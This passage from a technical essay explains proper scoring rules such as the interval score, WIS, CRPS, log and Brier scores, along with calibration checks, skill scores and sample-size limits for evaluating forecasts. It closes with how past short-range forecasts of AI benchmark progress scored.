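where αₖ and ISₖ belong to the *k*th interval. With many evenly spaced levels, the WIS comes very close to the CRPS, so it gives an evaluator most of the benefits of a full distribution from a short list of quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams, asked for 11 intervals and a median. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the same 11 levels, alongside the plain interval score for 80% intervals.

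FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, shows how the rules work on an AI forecast. The top score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Suppose four forecasters had given these 80% intervals a year earlier:

- **30 to 50** contains the result, so its interval score is its width, 20.
- **5 to 95** also contains the result and scores 90.
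- **20 to 38** misses by 2.7 points and scores 18 + 10 × 2.7 = 45.
- **20 to 30** misses by 10.7 points and scores 10 + 10 × 10.7 = 117.

The narrow interval that just missed beats the one that covers nearly every possible score, and the confident interval that missed by a lot comes last. The 20-to-38 interval would have stayed ahead of the 5-to-95 interval until the result reached 45.2, which is 7.2 points above 38.

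To apply the other rules, suppose each forecaster's distribution was normal and centred on the middle of their interval. The widest distribution then puts about 15% of its probability below 0 or above 100, which a careful forecaster would avoid. The WIS here uses the median, the 50% interval and the 80% interval. The 20-to-38 forecaster has a median of 29, which is 11.7 points off, and a 50% interval of 24.3 to 33.7, which has an interval score of 37.3. The 80% interval has a score of 45, so the WIS is (½ × 11.7 + ¼ × 37.3 + ⅒ × 45)/2.5 = 7.9.

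| 80% interval | Interval score | WIS | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 50 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 20 to 38 | 45 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 4.3 |
| 5 to 95 | 90 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 to 30 | 117 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 10.4 |

All four rules rank the forecasts in the same order, and the WIS stays within about a point of the CRPS even with only two intervals. But the gaps between forecasts vary a lot by rule. The near miss scores clearly better than the very wide forecast on the interval score and almost the same on the log score.

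### Why a bonus for narrowness doesn't work

Checking coverage is simpler, but it is not a proper scoring rule, either alone or combined with credit for narrow intervals. If forecasters earn a point whenever an interval contains the truth, they do best by always answering "0 to 100%". If they earn more the closer their overall coverage comes to 80%, they can use the trick described earlier and mix intervals that are certain to contain the truth with intervals that cannot.

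Adding a simple penalty for width can reward forecasters for misstating their uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator calculates a loss, where lower is better, by adding 0.02 for each point of width and subtracting 1 if the interval contains the truth. A very uncertain forecaster, whose beliefs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 25 points, has an honest 80% interval 64 points wide, which gives an expected loss of 0.02 × 64 − 0.8 = 0.48. A single value has no width and almost never contains the truth, so its expected loss is 0, and this forecaster does better by claiming certainty. For a well-informed forecaster with a standard deviation of 3 points, an honest 80% interval gives an expected loss of −0.65. Widening it until it has a 95% chance of containing the truth improves this to −0.71, so this forecaster does better by overstating their uncertainty.

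The underlying fault is that the loss does not depend on the confidence level. Forecasters do best by widening the interval until the density at its ends falls to 0.02, whether the evaluator asked for 50% or 99%. Gneiting and Raftery describe the same problem in interval estimation, in a paradox due to James Berger. Under a loss of this form, the standard interval for an unknown average does worse than one that shrinks to a point when the data are noisiest. Casella, Hwang and Robert studied the paradox and concluded that the loss function was at fault.

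As with the sharpness principle, correct overall coverage is not enough, even if you then pick the intervals that are narrowest on average. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts of a process much harder to predict at some times than others, using three ways of making 95% intervals. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. One method made its intervals as narrow as possible on average while keeping 95% coverage, by giving a single point when the process was most uncertain and making up the lost coverage at other times. Its average width was 3.79, against 4.00 for intervals based on the true odds at each moment, but its interval score was worse, at 10.64 against 9.55. Intervals that ignored the current state of the process averaged 5.45 wide and scored 16.09.

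Improper scores can also badly mislead forecasters on real data. Gneiting and Raftery took about 16,000 forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The runs varied too little, with a typical spread of 2.13 millibars against a typical error of 3.30. Gneiting and Raftery then found the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best score under each rule. The best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. It was 0.05 under a rule that rewards the density placed on the outcome without taking its logarithm, and 0.02 under one that rewards the probability placed within one millibar of the outcome. Using either of the last two factors would have made overconfident forecasts almost completely certain.

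### The log score against the CRPS

The rule that counts probability within one millibar was meant to give credit for near misses. The log score depends only on the density at the value that occurred and ignores how much probability lay close by, whereas the CRPS takes distance into account. Bracher and colleagues show that this difference can reverse a ranking, using the weighted interval score (WIS), which approximates the CRPS. One forecast of a count has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and another has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190, far above both means. Lower is better on both scores. The first forecast has a slightly better log score, 9.37 to 9.69, because its wider spread makes 190 a little less implausible. The second has a better WIS, 87.8 to 103.9, because it lies closer to 190. If the count is hospital beds, a manager who prepared for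 the 95th percentile would have had 118 beds under the first forecast and 128 under the second, so the second was more useful.

Defenders of the log score reply that a forecast should be judged only by the probability it gave to what happened. The statistician José Bernardo took this view, and proved that, under mild conditions, every proper score that depends only on the density at the outcome is a version of the log score. The log score also measures evidence. Gneiting and Raftery point out that the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio by which the outcome should shift a reader's odds that one forecaster rather than the other has the right model. In the FrontierMath example, the 20-to-30 forecaster scored 5.9 worse than the 5-to-95 forecaster, which is a Bayes factor of about 350 to 1 in favour of the vaguer forecaster from a single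 question.

The CRPS penalizes large misses much less than the log score does. The 20-to-30 forecaster gave a score of 40.7 or higher about a 1 in 35,000 chance, yet their CRPS is only one and a half times that of a forecaster who claimed to know almost nothing. For a normal forecast, the log score grows with the square of a large miss, whereas the CRPS grows in proportion to it. If people relied on the claim that a higher score was nearly impossible, the CRPS penalizes the forecaster too lightly.

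Evidence also suggests that the log score can make better use of limited data. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated outcomes from a known distribution and scored five forecasters, one of whom used the true distribution. With 1,000 outcomes, the log score ranked the forecasters in the order that a million outcomes later confirmed. The CRPS did not, and in one version of the test it placed the true distribution third. But even with a million outcomes, many differences were not statistically significant. AI forecasters usually have a few dozen settled questions, so neither rule can reliably rank close competitors.

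The log score's sensitivity is a weakness when one bad forecast decides the whole result. A forecaster who gives zero probability to what happens gets an infinite log score, whatever they did on other questions. The large factor of 2.41 in the sea-level study came partly from occasions when the five weather runs happened to agree almost perfectly. The log score penalised those forecasts so heavily that it favoured widening all the others. In a contest to predict seasonal flu in the United States, two of the 26 models that Bracher and colleagues compared did fairly well on the CRPS but extremely badly on the log score. The two models' central estimates were good, but they gave too little probability to extreme outcomes.

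Organisers have tried to soften the log score in ways that make it improper. The flu contest capped the loss at 10, so a forecaster who believed an event had a chance below about 1 in 8,000 could expect a better score by reporting zero. Until the 2018/2019 season the contest also counted the probability in neighbouring categories as correct, which was improper for the same reason as the one-millibar rule. Bracher and colleagues found that the WIS, which is proper, ranked the flu models much as this tolerant score did, so evaluators can use it to give credit for near misses.

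The log score also has practical problems for numerical AI forecasts. It can't be computed from quantiles alone. An evaluator could draw a smooth curve between the quantiles, but would have to guess how the probability is spread beyond the outermost ones, where large misses fall. The log score can also be gamed when a benchmark has a fixed number of problems, because only certain benchmark scores are possible. A forecaster who knows those scores can put tall, narrow spikes of density on exactly those values and get an excellent log score without knowing anything about AI. Gneiting and Raftery report a similar problem in a 2005 forecasting challenge. Evaluators can avoid it by asking for the probability of each possible benchmark score or range of scores, or by using the CRPS.

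One clear advantage of the log score over the CRPS, the interval score and the WIS is that the choice of units doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters. Switching from dollars to billions of dollars, or from revenue to its logarithm, adds the same amount to every forecaster's log score on a question, so the differences between them stay the same. The other three scores are in the units of the forecast. RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems, has scores around 1, while FrontierMath scores run from 0 to 100, so an average CRPS across the two would depend almost entirely on FrontierMath.

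### Matching the rule to the question

The WIS is usually the best choice for benchmark scores. Forecasters can supply a median with a 50% and an 80% interval in a minute or two, near misses get the partial credit they deserve, and the result is in percentage points, which readers understand. An evaluator who combines benchmarks with different scales should first divide each score by a fixed amount, such as the range of plausible results, and announce that amount before forecasting begins. The plain interval score is acceptable when a forecaster has published only one interval. However, it doesn't depend on where inside the interval the outcome falls, so the 30-to-50 forecaster would have received the same 20 points for a result of 31 or 49.

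Revenue needs the WIS too, but on a logarithmic scale, because it can grow several-fold in a year. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's account, up from roughly $6.4 billion for the first two a year earlier. Suppose one forecaster had given an 80% interval of $8 billion to $24 billion and another $20 billion to $110 billion. Their interval scores show how much the scale matters:

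| 80% interval | Score in billions of dollars | Score on natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion to $24 billion | 16 + 10 × 6.4 = 80 | 1.10 + 10 × 0.24 = 3.46 |
| $20 billion to $110 billion | 90 | 1.70 |

In dollars, the forecaster whose interval missed the result wins. On the log scale, the one whose interval contained it wins easily, because the scale measures width by the ratio of the interval's ends. Gneiting and Raftery prove that quantile scores stay proper under any order-preserving transformation, so honest forecasts get the best expected score in both columns. Forecasters don't need to change their answers, since the 90th percentile of log revenue is the log of the 90th percentile of revenue.

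Bracher and colleagues argue for scoring epidemic forecasts in natural units, because predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than predicting 2 when 4 occur. Someone deciding how many billions to invest in data centres might say the same about revenue forecasts. But if the aim is to measure how well a forecaster understands AI's growth, predicting half the true revenue is about as bad an error for a small company as for a large one. Since the choice between absolute and relative error can change which forecaster scores best, the evaluator must make it before seeing the results.

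For yes-or-no events, the choice between the Brier and log scores depends on how much small probabilities matter. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did raise it, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.49 and a log score of 1.20. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.98 and 4.61, and a forecast of 0.01% would have scored 1.00 and 9.21. The Brier score hardly distinguishes the last two forecasts, although one gave the event a probability a hundred times lower than the other.

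This difference can be interpreted through the decisions of many people who each take some precaution if the probability of an event exceeds their own threshold *q*. Any proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted average of the losses these people incur by relying on the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery, drawing on work by Mark Schervish and others, explain that the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights each by 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)). A person who acts at 1% therefore counts about 25 times as much under the log score as a person who acts at 50%.

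The same weighting affects contests that mix common and rare events. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the other questions, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but lowers the Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets the better average, about 0.10. Under the log score, the two are almost level, at 0.35 and 0.34, if the second forecaster reaches 0.15 with calibrated forecasts of 82% or 18%. An evaluator who cares about foreseeing unusual AI incidents should be uneasy about a Brier ranking, because it gives so little credit for predicting rare events perfectly.

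However, the log score is more vulnerable than the Brier score to mistakes in settling questions. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool settled the questions. Suppose the rate is 2% and a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 99.9% chance. The question then has about a 97.9% chance of settling as yes. Reporting 99.9% instead of 97.9% makes the expected log score 43% worse but the expected Brier score only 2% worse. The log score is still proper for predicting how the question will settle, but it partly measures how well forecasters guess the rate of settlement errors.

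The Brier score is the safer main measure for most yes-or-no questions about AI, where probabilities between 5% and 95% are common and deciding the outcome takes some judgment. The log score is better when the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters and the outcome will be beyond dispute, though very small probabilities cause other problems. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores along with calibration, which is easy when forecasters have given probabilities. The evaluator should still name the main score in advance, because the best forecaster under one proper rule can differ from the best under another.

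Fixing the set of questions in advance is equally important. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen explain that selecting extreme outcomes afterwards makes even a proper score improper. An evaluator would make this mistake by scoring only the benchmarks on which results jumped, to see who predicted the jumps. If an evaluator will score a forecast only when the result is above 80%, a forecaster who thinks that has a 10% chance has an incentive to say it is certain, because the evaluator will ignore the forecast otherwise. An evaluator who is especially interested in high results can instead use a version of the CRPS that gives more weight to thresholds above 80%, provided that it applies to every question, including those where nothing unusual happened.

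## Testing calibration and skill when questions are few and related

A forecaster's average score doesn't show what went wrong, even under a proper scoring rule and with questions fixed in advance. Someone with a mediocre Brier score may know very little, or may know a lot but make overconfident forecasts. Evaluators can tell these cases apart by charting calibration, splitting the score into parts and comparing it with a baseline forecast. But these methods come from fields like meteorology, which have thousands of forecasts to score, and they work much less well on a few dozen related questions about AI.

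### Charts of calibration

For yes-or-no questions, the standard chart is the *reliability diagram*. The evaluator groups forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the events in each group happened. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. If events given 80% happen 60% of the time and events given 5% happen 10% of the time, the points form a line flatter than the diagonal, a sign of overconfidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) plots the forecasts of three language models beside the combined forecasts of users on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The combined forecasts stay close to the diagonal, while the models are overconfident between 30% and 70%.

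Forecasters rarely repeat exactly the same probabilities, so evaluators usually sort them into bins, and the choice of bins can change the calibration diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, charted 86 daily forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, and got very different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose a method that derives the bins from the data. Each distinct probability starts as its own group. If the event happened less often in one group than in the group with the next lower probability, the method merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies never fall as the probabilities rise. They also simulate outcomes for a forecaster whose probabilities are all correct, and use the results to draw a band around the diagonal, where observed frequencies equal forecast probabilities. Points inside the band are little evidence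 of miscalibration, although the calculation assumes that the questions are independent.

For numerical forecasts, evaluators use the *probability integral transform*, or PIT, which is *F*(*y*), the probability that the forecaster gave to a result at or below the actual one. In the FrontierMath example, the result of 40.7% has a PIT of 0.54 for the 30-to-50 forecaster and 0.95 for the 20-to-38 forecaster. A tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of a calibrated forecaster's distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on, so a histogram of many PIT values should be flat.

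Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulate outcomes with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to show what happens when it isn't. The last two columns of the table follow from the normal curve.

| Shape of histogram | Fault | Forecast | Outcomes in lowest tenth | Outcomes in highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None visible | Mean 0, s.d. 1 | 10% | 10% |
| U-shaped | Too narrow | Mean 0, s.d. 0.75 | 17% | 17% |
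| Humped | Too wide | Mean 0, s.d. 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Sloped | Biased | Mean 0.5, s.d. 1 | 22% | 4% |

The forecast in the last row is too high, so the histogram slopes down to the right. If a forecaster kept underestimating AI progress, the histogram would slope up to the right. A U shape is more ambiguous, because forecasts that are far too high on some topics and far too low on others can also produce one.

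Evaluators who have only a median, a 50% interval and an 80% interval can make a rough version of the chart. The median and the four interval endpoints create six ranges, which should contain 10%, 15%, 25%, 25%, 15% and 10% of outcomes. When there are few questions, Gneiting and colleagues consider it adequate to plot the cumulative distribution of PIT values against a straight line, which requires no bins.

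A flat histogram doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything. In the weather simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster and the base-rate forecaster both have flat histograms. Hamill's forecaster, whose every forecast is wrong, has a histogram that looks flat because its running total never differs from that of a flat one by more than about a third of a percentage point. Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused forecaster fail a check that compares the average of all the forecast distributions with the distribution of actual outcomes, but the base-rate forecaster passes it.

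Proper scores do separate the ideal forecaster from the base-rate one. A calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation σ has an expected CRPS of σ/√π and an expected log score of ½ ln(2πσ²) + ½. The ideal forecaster has σ = 1, which gives 0.564 and 1.419. The base-rate forecaster has σ = √2, which gives 0.798 and 1.766. (The simulated CRPS averages of 0.56 and 0.78 differ slightly from these figures by chance.)

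### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can be split into parts that show how much a forecaster lost through miscalibration and gained through discrimination. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability *f*ₖ on *n*ₖ of *N* questions, and the event happens on a share *o*ₖ of them. By the same algebra as for the expected Brier score, the average score in that group is

(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ).

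The last term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. If *b* is the base rate across all the questions, the total variance is *b*(1 − *b*), and it equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them. Substituting for the average within groups gives

Brier = Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ(*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first term is miscalibration, the gap between the forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happened. The second is discrimination, which is subtracted because it improves the score. The third is uncertainty, which depends only on the questions. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this split in 1973.

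Suppose four forecasters answer the same 100 questions, which have a 30% base rate. The first always says 30%. The second says 60% on 40 of the questions, where the event happens 24 times, and 10% on the other 60, where it happens 6 times. The other two sort the questions the same way but give probabilities that are too extreme.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
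|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.464 |
| 80% or 5% | 0.0175 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.1675 | 0.519 |
| 95% or 1% | 0.0539 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.2039 | 0.773 |

The 80%/5% forecaster is miscalibrated but still easily beats the perfectly calibrated one who repeats the base rate. Even the 95%/1% forecaster slightly beats the base-rate forecaster on the Brier score, but not on the log score, which heavily penalizes the 16 events that were forecast at 95% and didn't happen. The log score can be split in the same way, and *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) applies the split to solar flare forecasts under both scores.

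The split can reveal that a forecast with a bad total score still contains useful knowledge. Always stating the base rate for rain in Niamey would have scored 0.244. A leading weather model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, did worse, at 0.266. Yet its discrimination was 0.044, higher than the 0.032 of a reference forecast based on past rainfall, which scored 0.234 overall. The model's miscalibration of 0.066 more than cancelled this advantage. Miscalibration is often easier to repair than poor discrimination, because relabelling the probabilities can be enough, as in Foster and Hart's rain example.

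The split can also show that the better-calibrated forecaster is less useful. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had several 2025 language models forecast 1,499 questions, mostly about news events. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, with miscalibration of 0.015 against 0.018. But its discrimination was lower, at 0.067 against 0.076, so its Brier score was worse.

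On 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues also gave Gemini 3 Pro research and forecasts on related sub-questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The whole gain came from better calibration, with miscalibration falling from 0.026 to 0.008. Discrimination, the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, worsened from 0.091 to 0.083.

The papal-election example from Paleka and colleagues works the same way. Summed over the 100 questions, uncertainty is 0.99 for both forecasters. For the forecaster who gave five front-runners 10% each, miscalibration adds 0.05 and discrimination subtracts 0.19, for a total of 0.85.

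Even that 0.05 may not reflect a real mistake. Only one cardinal can win, so the front-runners' success rate has to be either 0% or 20%. It can't match the stated 10%, even if 10% was the right probability for each of them.

Small groups generally cause this problem. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster answers 20 independent questions, four each at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The expected squared gap in a group is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the stated probability and *n* is the number of questions in the group, so the split shows miscalibration of 0.0425 on average. That is more than twice the figure for the 80%/5% forecaster, who was exaggerating. The split also overstates discrimination, by 0.034 on average. With so few questions, it is better to use two or three broad groups, or to skip the split and compare total scores.

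### Skill against a baseline

Whether a Brier score of 0.15 is good depends on how well someone could have done without expertise. Evaluators often express this as a *skill score*:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the baseline gets 0, and one who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide for meteorologists, gives the usual baselines as random chance, no change and the long-run base rate.

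Whether a forecaster appears skilled can depend on the baseline. The 60%/10% forecaster's Brier score of 0.15 gives them 40% skill against a forecast of 50% on every question, and 29% against the base rate. If a prediction market scored 0.14 on the same questions, the forecaster's skill against the market would be −7%. Even someone who always says 30% has 16% skill against a constant 50%.

For AI benchmarks, the most important choice of baseline is usually between no change and a continued trend. Suppose the top score on a benchmark rose from 40% to 60% last year. A forecaster predicts 75% for this year, and the result is 78%. The forecast is off by 3 points, the no-change baseline by 18, and the trend baseline, which predicts 80%, by 2. Measured by absolute error, the forecaster's skill is 83% against no change and −50% against the trend. When progress is steady, a forecaster needs very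 little knowledge of AI to beat the no-change baseline.

A full distribution should also be compared with a baseline that has a spread, such as one based on the trend's past errors. The CRPS treats a single number as a claim of certainty, which makes a single-number baseline too easy to beat.

Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring forecasting systems by how much they outperform the human crowd. A language model can often find the crowd's forecast online, so matching it is weak evidence of skill. The crowd forecast is a demanding baseline, but it exists only for questions that a crowd has already forecast.

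Pooling different kinds of questions can make a forecaster with no skill appear skilled. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two islands where nobody can predict the weather better than by giving each island's long-run odds. Temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 on both islands and average +1 on one and −1 on the other, so the chance of a day above zero is 84% on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Repeating those odds every day gives a Brier score of 0.133. An evaluator who pools the islands and uses the overall base rate of 50% as the baseline gets a Brier score of 0.25 for that baseline, and so credits the forecaster with 47% skill.

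A set of AI questions can easily have the same flaw. If 50 questions are about whether a benchmark record will fall this quarter, with a base rate of 90%, and 50 are about rare corporate events, with a base rate of 10%, a forecaster who knows only those two rates can get 64% skill against the pooled base rate of 50%. This would appear as discrimination in the Brier split. Hamill and Juras recommend a separate baseline for each group, ideally with base rates taken from independent data rather than from the outcomes being scored.

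Question selection can also favour a baseline. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 language models on events in simulated worlds, including worlds from the strategy game FreeCiv. Its "mid-range" questions excluded events that were nearly certain or nearly impossible. Most of the remaining candidates had probabilities towards the ends of that range, but the selection took equal numbers from each probability band. This gave extra weight to questions near 50%, on which always saying 50% does well. The models' average excess Brier score, the part due to their own errors, was 0.141, against 0.075 for a constant 50%. Reweighting the questions to match the candidates changed these figures to 0.143 and 0.096, so the models still did worse than the baseline, but the gap was about 30% smaller.

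When questions are few, skill scores also make a forecaster look worse, on average, than an equally good baseline. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two forecasters whose errors follow the same normal distribution. Under squared error, the expected skill of either forecaster against the other over *N* questions is 1 − *N*/(*N* − 2), or −11% for 20 questions. Wheatcroft prefers the plain difference between the two average scores, which is zero on average for equally good forecasters. The difference also keeps a proper scoring rule proper, whereas Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that dividing by a baseline's score may not.

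### How little twenty questions prove

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 80% intervals on 20 independent questions. On average, 16 intervals will be hits, meaning they contain the true value. The chance of 11 or fewer hits is 1.0%, and the chance of all 20 is 1.2%. Any result from 12 to 19 hits, or 60% to 95% coverage, is therefore compatible with perfect calibration at the usual 5% significance level.

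Passing such a test is weak evidence of calibration. A forecaster whose "80%" intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time still has about a 60% chance of passing with 12 to 19 hits. An evaluator needs about 36 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this overconfidence, and about 140 if the intervals contain the truth 70% of the time.

Few sets of AI questions are that large. In a major 2022 tournament on existential risk, only 38 of the 172 questions have settled, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and some of those are about subjects other than AI, such as bioweapons and renewable energy.

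Ranking two forecasters is also hard. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a 2023 simulation by Nikos Bosse, compares a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, with others who add random noise to it. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average got the better log score in about 24% of contests with 50 questions. A forecaster with twice as much noise did so in about 8%. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time.

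One commenter on the simulation wondered whether a gap too small to detect with 100 questions matters. An error of several percentage points can matter to someone deciding whether to pay for a precaution, though it may not matter for forecasters' reputations.

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculate how many questions it takes to show that an AI forecaster beats a prediction market. Their company runs a contest that scores forecasters by the difference between each forecaster's Brier score and the market's. An edge of 0.02 takes about 350 settled questions to detect with 80% probability, and an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many.

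An edge of 0.02 is fairly large. A forecaster who always states the true probability gets it only if the market is off by about 14 percentage points on every question, since 0.14² ≈ 0.02. But on a single question with a true probability near 50%, chance alone typically moves the difference between their scores by about 0.14, seven times the edge.

### When one surprise moves every answer

All these calculations assume independent questions, but one strong new model can push many benchmark results above the forecasts at once. When each pair of outcomes has correlation ρ, the average of *n* outcomes varies as much as the average of

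*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 20/10.5, or about two.

| Correlation | Weight of 20 questions | Weight of 100 questions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the correlation between questions is ρ, the effective number of independent questions cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding more benchmarks soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator learns hardly more from 100 questions than from 20.

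Correlation between questions can make a calibrated forecaster look badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 20 questions. Whether each interval hits has a 71% chance of being determined by one shared surprise, and is otherwise determined by independent chance. The results of any two questions then have a correlation of 0.5. If the shared outcome is a hit, which has an 80% chance, the forecaster gets about 19 hits out of 20. If it is a miss, the forecaster gets about 5. A test that accepts 12 to 19 hits would wrongly reject this forecaster 44% of the time, compared with 2% if the questions were independent.

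The relevant correlation is the one between the quantities the evaluator averages, which may differ from the correlation between the benchmark scores. If scores follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.5, hits on 80% intervals correlate at only about 0.16, because a surprise that pushes one score out of its interval may leave another inside. Twenty intervals are then about as informative as five independent ones. A test for bias averages the errors themselves, which still correlate at 0.5, so twenty errors are only about as informative as two independent ones.

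Related questions can also reward forecasters who gamble. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and each of 20 events has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. An honest forecaster says 50% for every event and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who bets on fast progress says 90% for every event and has a much worse expected score of 0.41. But half the time progress is fast, and the gambler beats the honest forecaster with a score of about 0.09. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example, in which a language model's forecasts on every political question assume that a particular candidate is certain to win the presidential election. If an evaluator tests many models with different biases, the top scorer has probably been lucky in this way.

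Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, varying both when forecasts are made and when questions settle. Forecasts made in January for March, June and December all depend on what the forecaster believed in January. For AI, an evaluator could collect a new round of forecasts every quarter and treat each round as roughly one observation when calculating the margin of error. Eight rounds of 20 questions would then count as closer to 8 observations than 160, and even 8 would be too many if one long boom in AI progress affected every round.

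Even a long series of quarterly rounds would test only short-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that forecasters may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on a particular benchmark by a given year, yet poorly calibrated on when AI will reach human-level general intelligence.

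## How short-range forecasts of AI progress have scored

The main AI forecasts with known outcomes were made between a few months and three years in advance. Most underestimated AI progress, though not on every question. Few organisers have published enough to show whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow, too wide or about right.

### The benchmark contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants gave a probability distribution for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two benchmarks tested language models: MATH, a set of math contest problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The other two tested computer vision.

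| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the contestants' combined 90% intervals. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of four independent questions only about 5% of the time. The forecasts for language models were therefore centred too low, with intervals too narrow to cover the error.

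The MATH forecast of 12.7% was about 38 points too low. A new model, Minerva, had raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its results came out on the day the question settled. If they had come out a day later, the forecast would have been about six points too high. When one model can produce a jump like this, a forecaster should put substantial probability both on a score near the current record and on one far above it.

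Hypermind's software may have contributed to the narrowness of the forecasts. A contestant commenting on Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) recalled that the site capped how wide a distribution could be. But the cap can't explain the whole miss. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, to predict what the MATH record would be in 2026, without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

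In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of the record scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for June 2023. The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's contestants did better than either on MATH, because their distribution was narrower and still contained the result. But the MMLU result was far outside their distribution, and Steinhardt ranked them last overall.

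The log score supports that ranking. Halving the width of a well-centred normal distribution improves the score by at most ln 2, or 0.69, while a result three standard deviations from the centre scores 4.5 lower than one at the centre. Still, as Steinhardt acknowledges, two questions are very few for ranking forecasters.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament covered a longer horizon and a wider range of subjects. From June to October, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and try to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had settled. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred. The table shows the institute's figures for three benchmarks (QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts) and for AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical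 Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The log losses are calculated from the probabilities.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' log loss | Experts' log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.38 | 1.54 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 2.63 | 1.39 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.77 | 2.45 |
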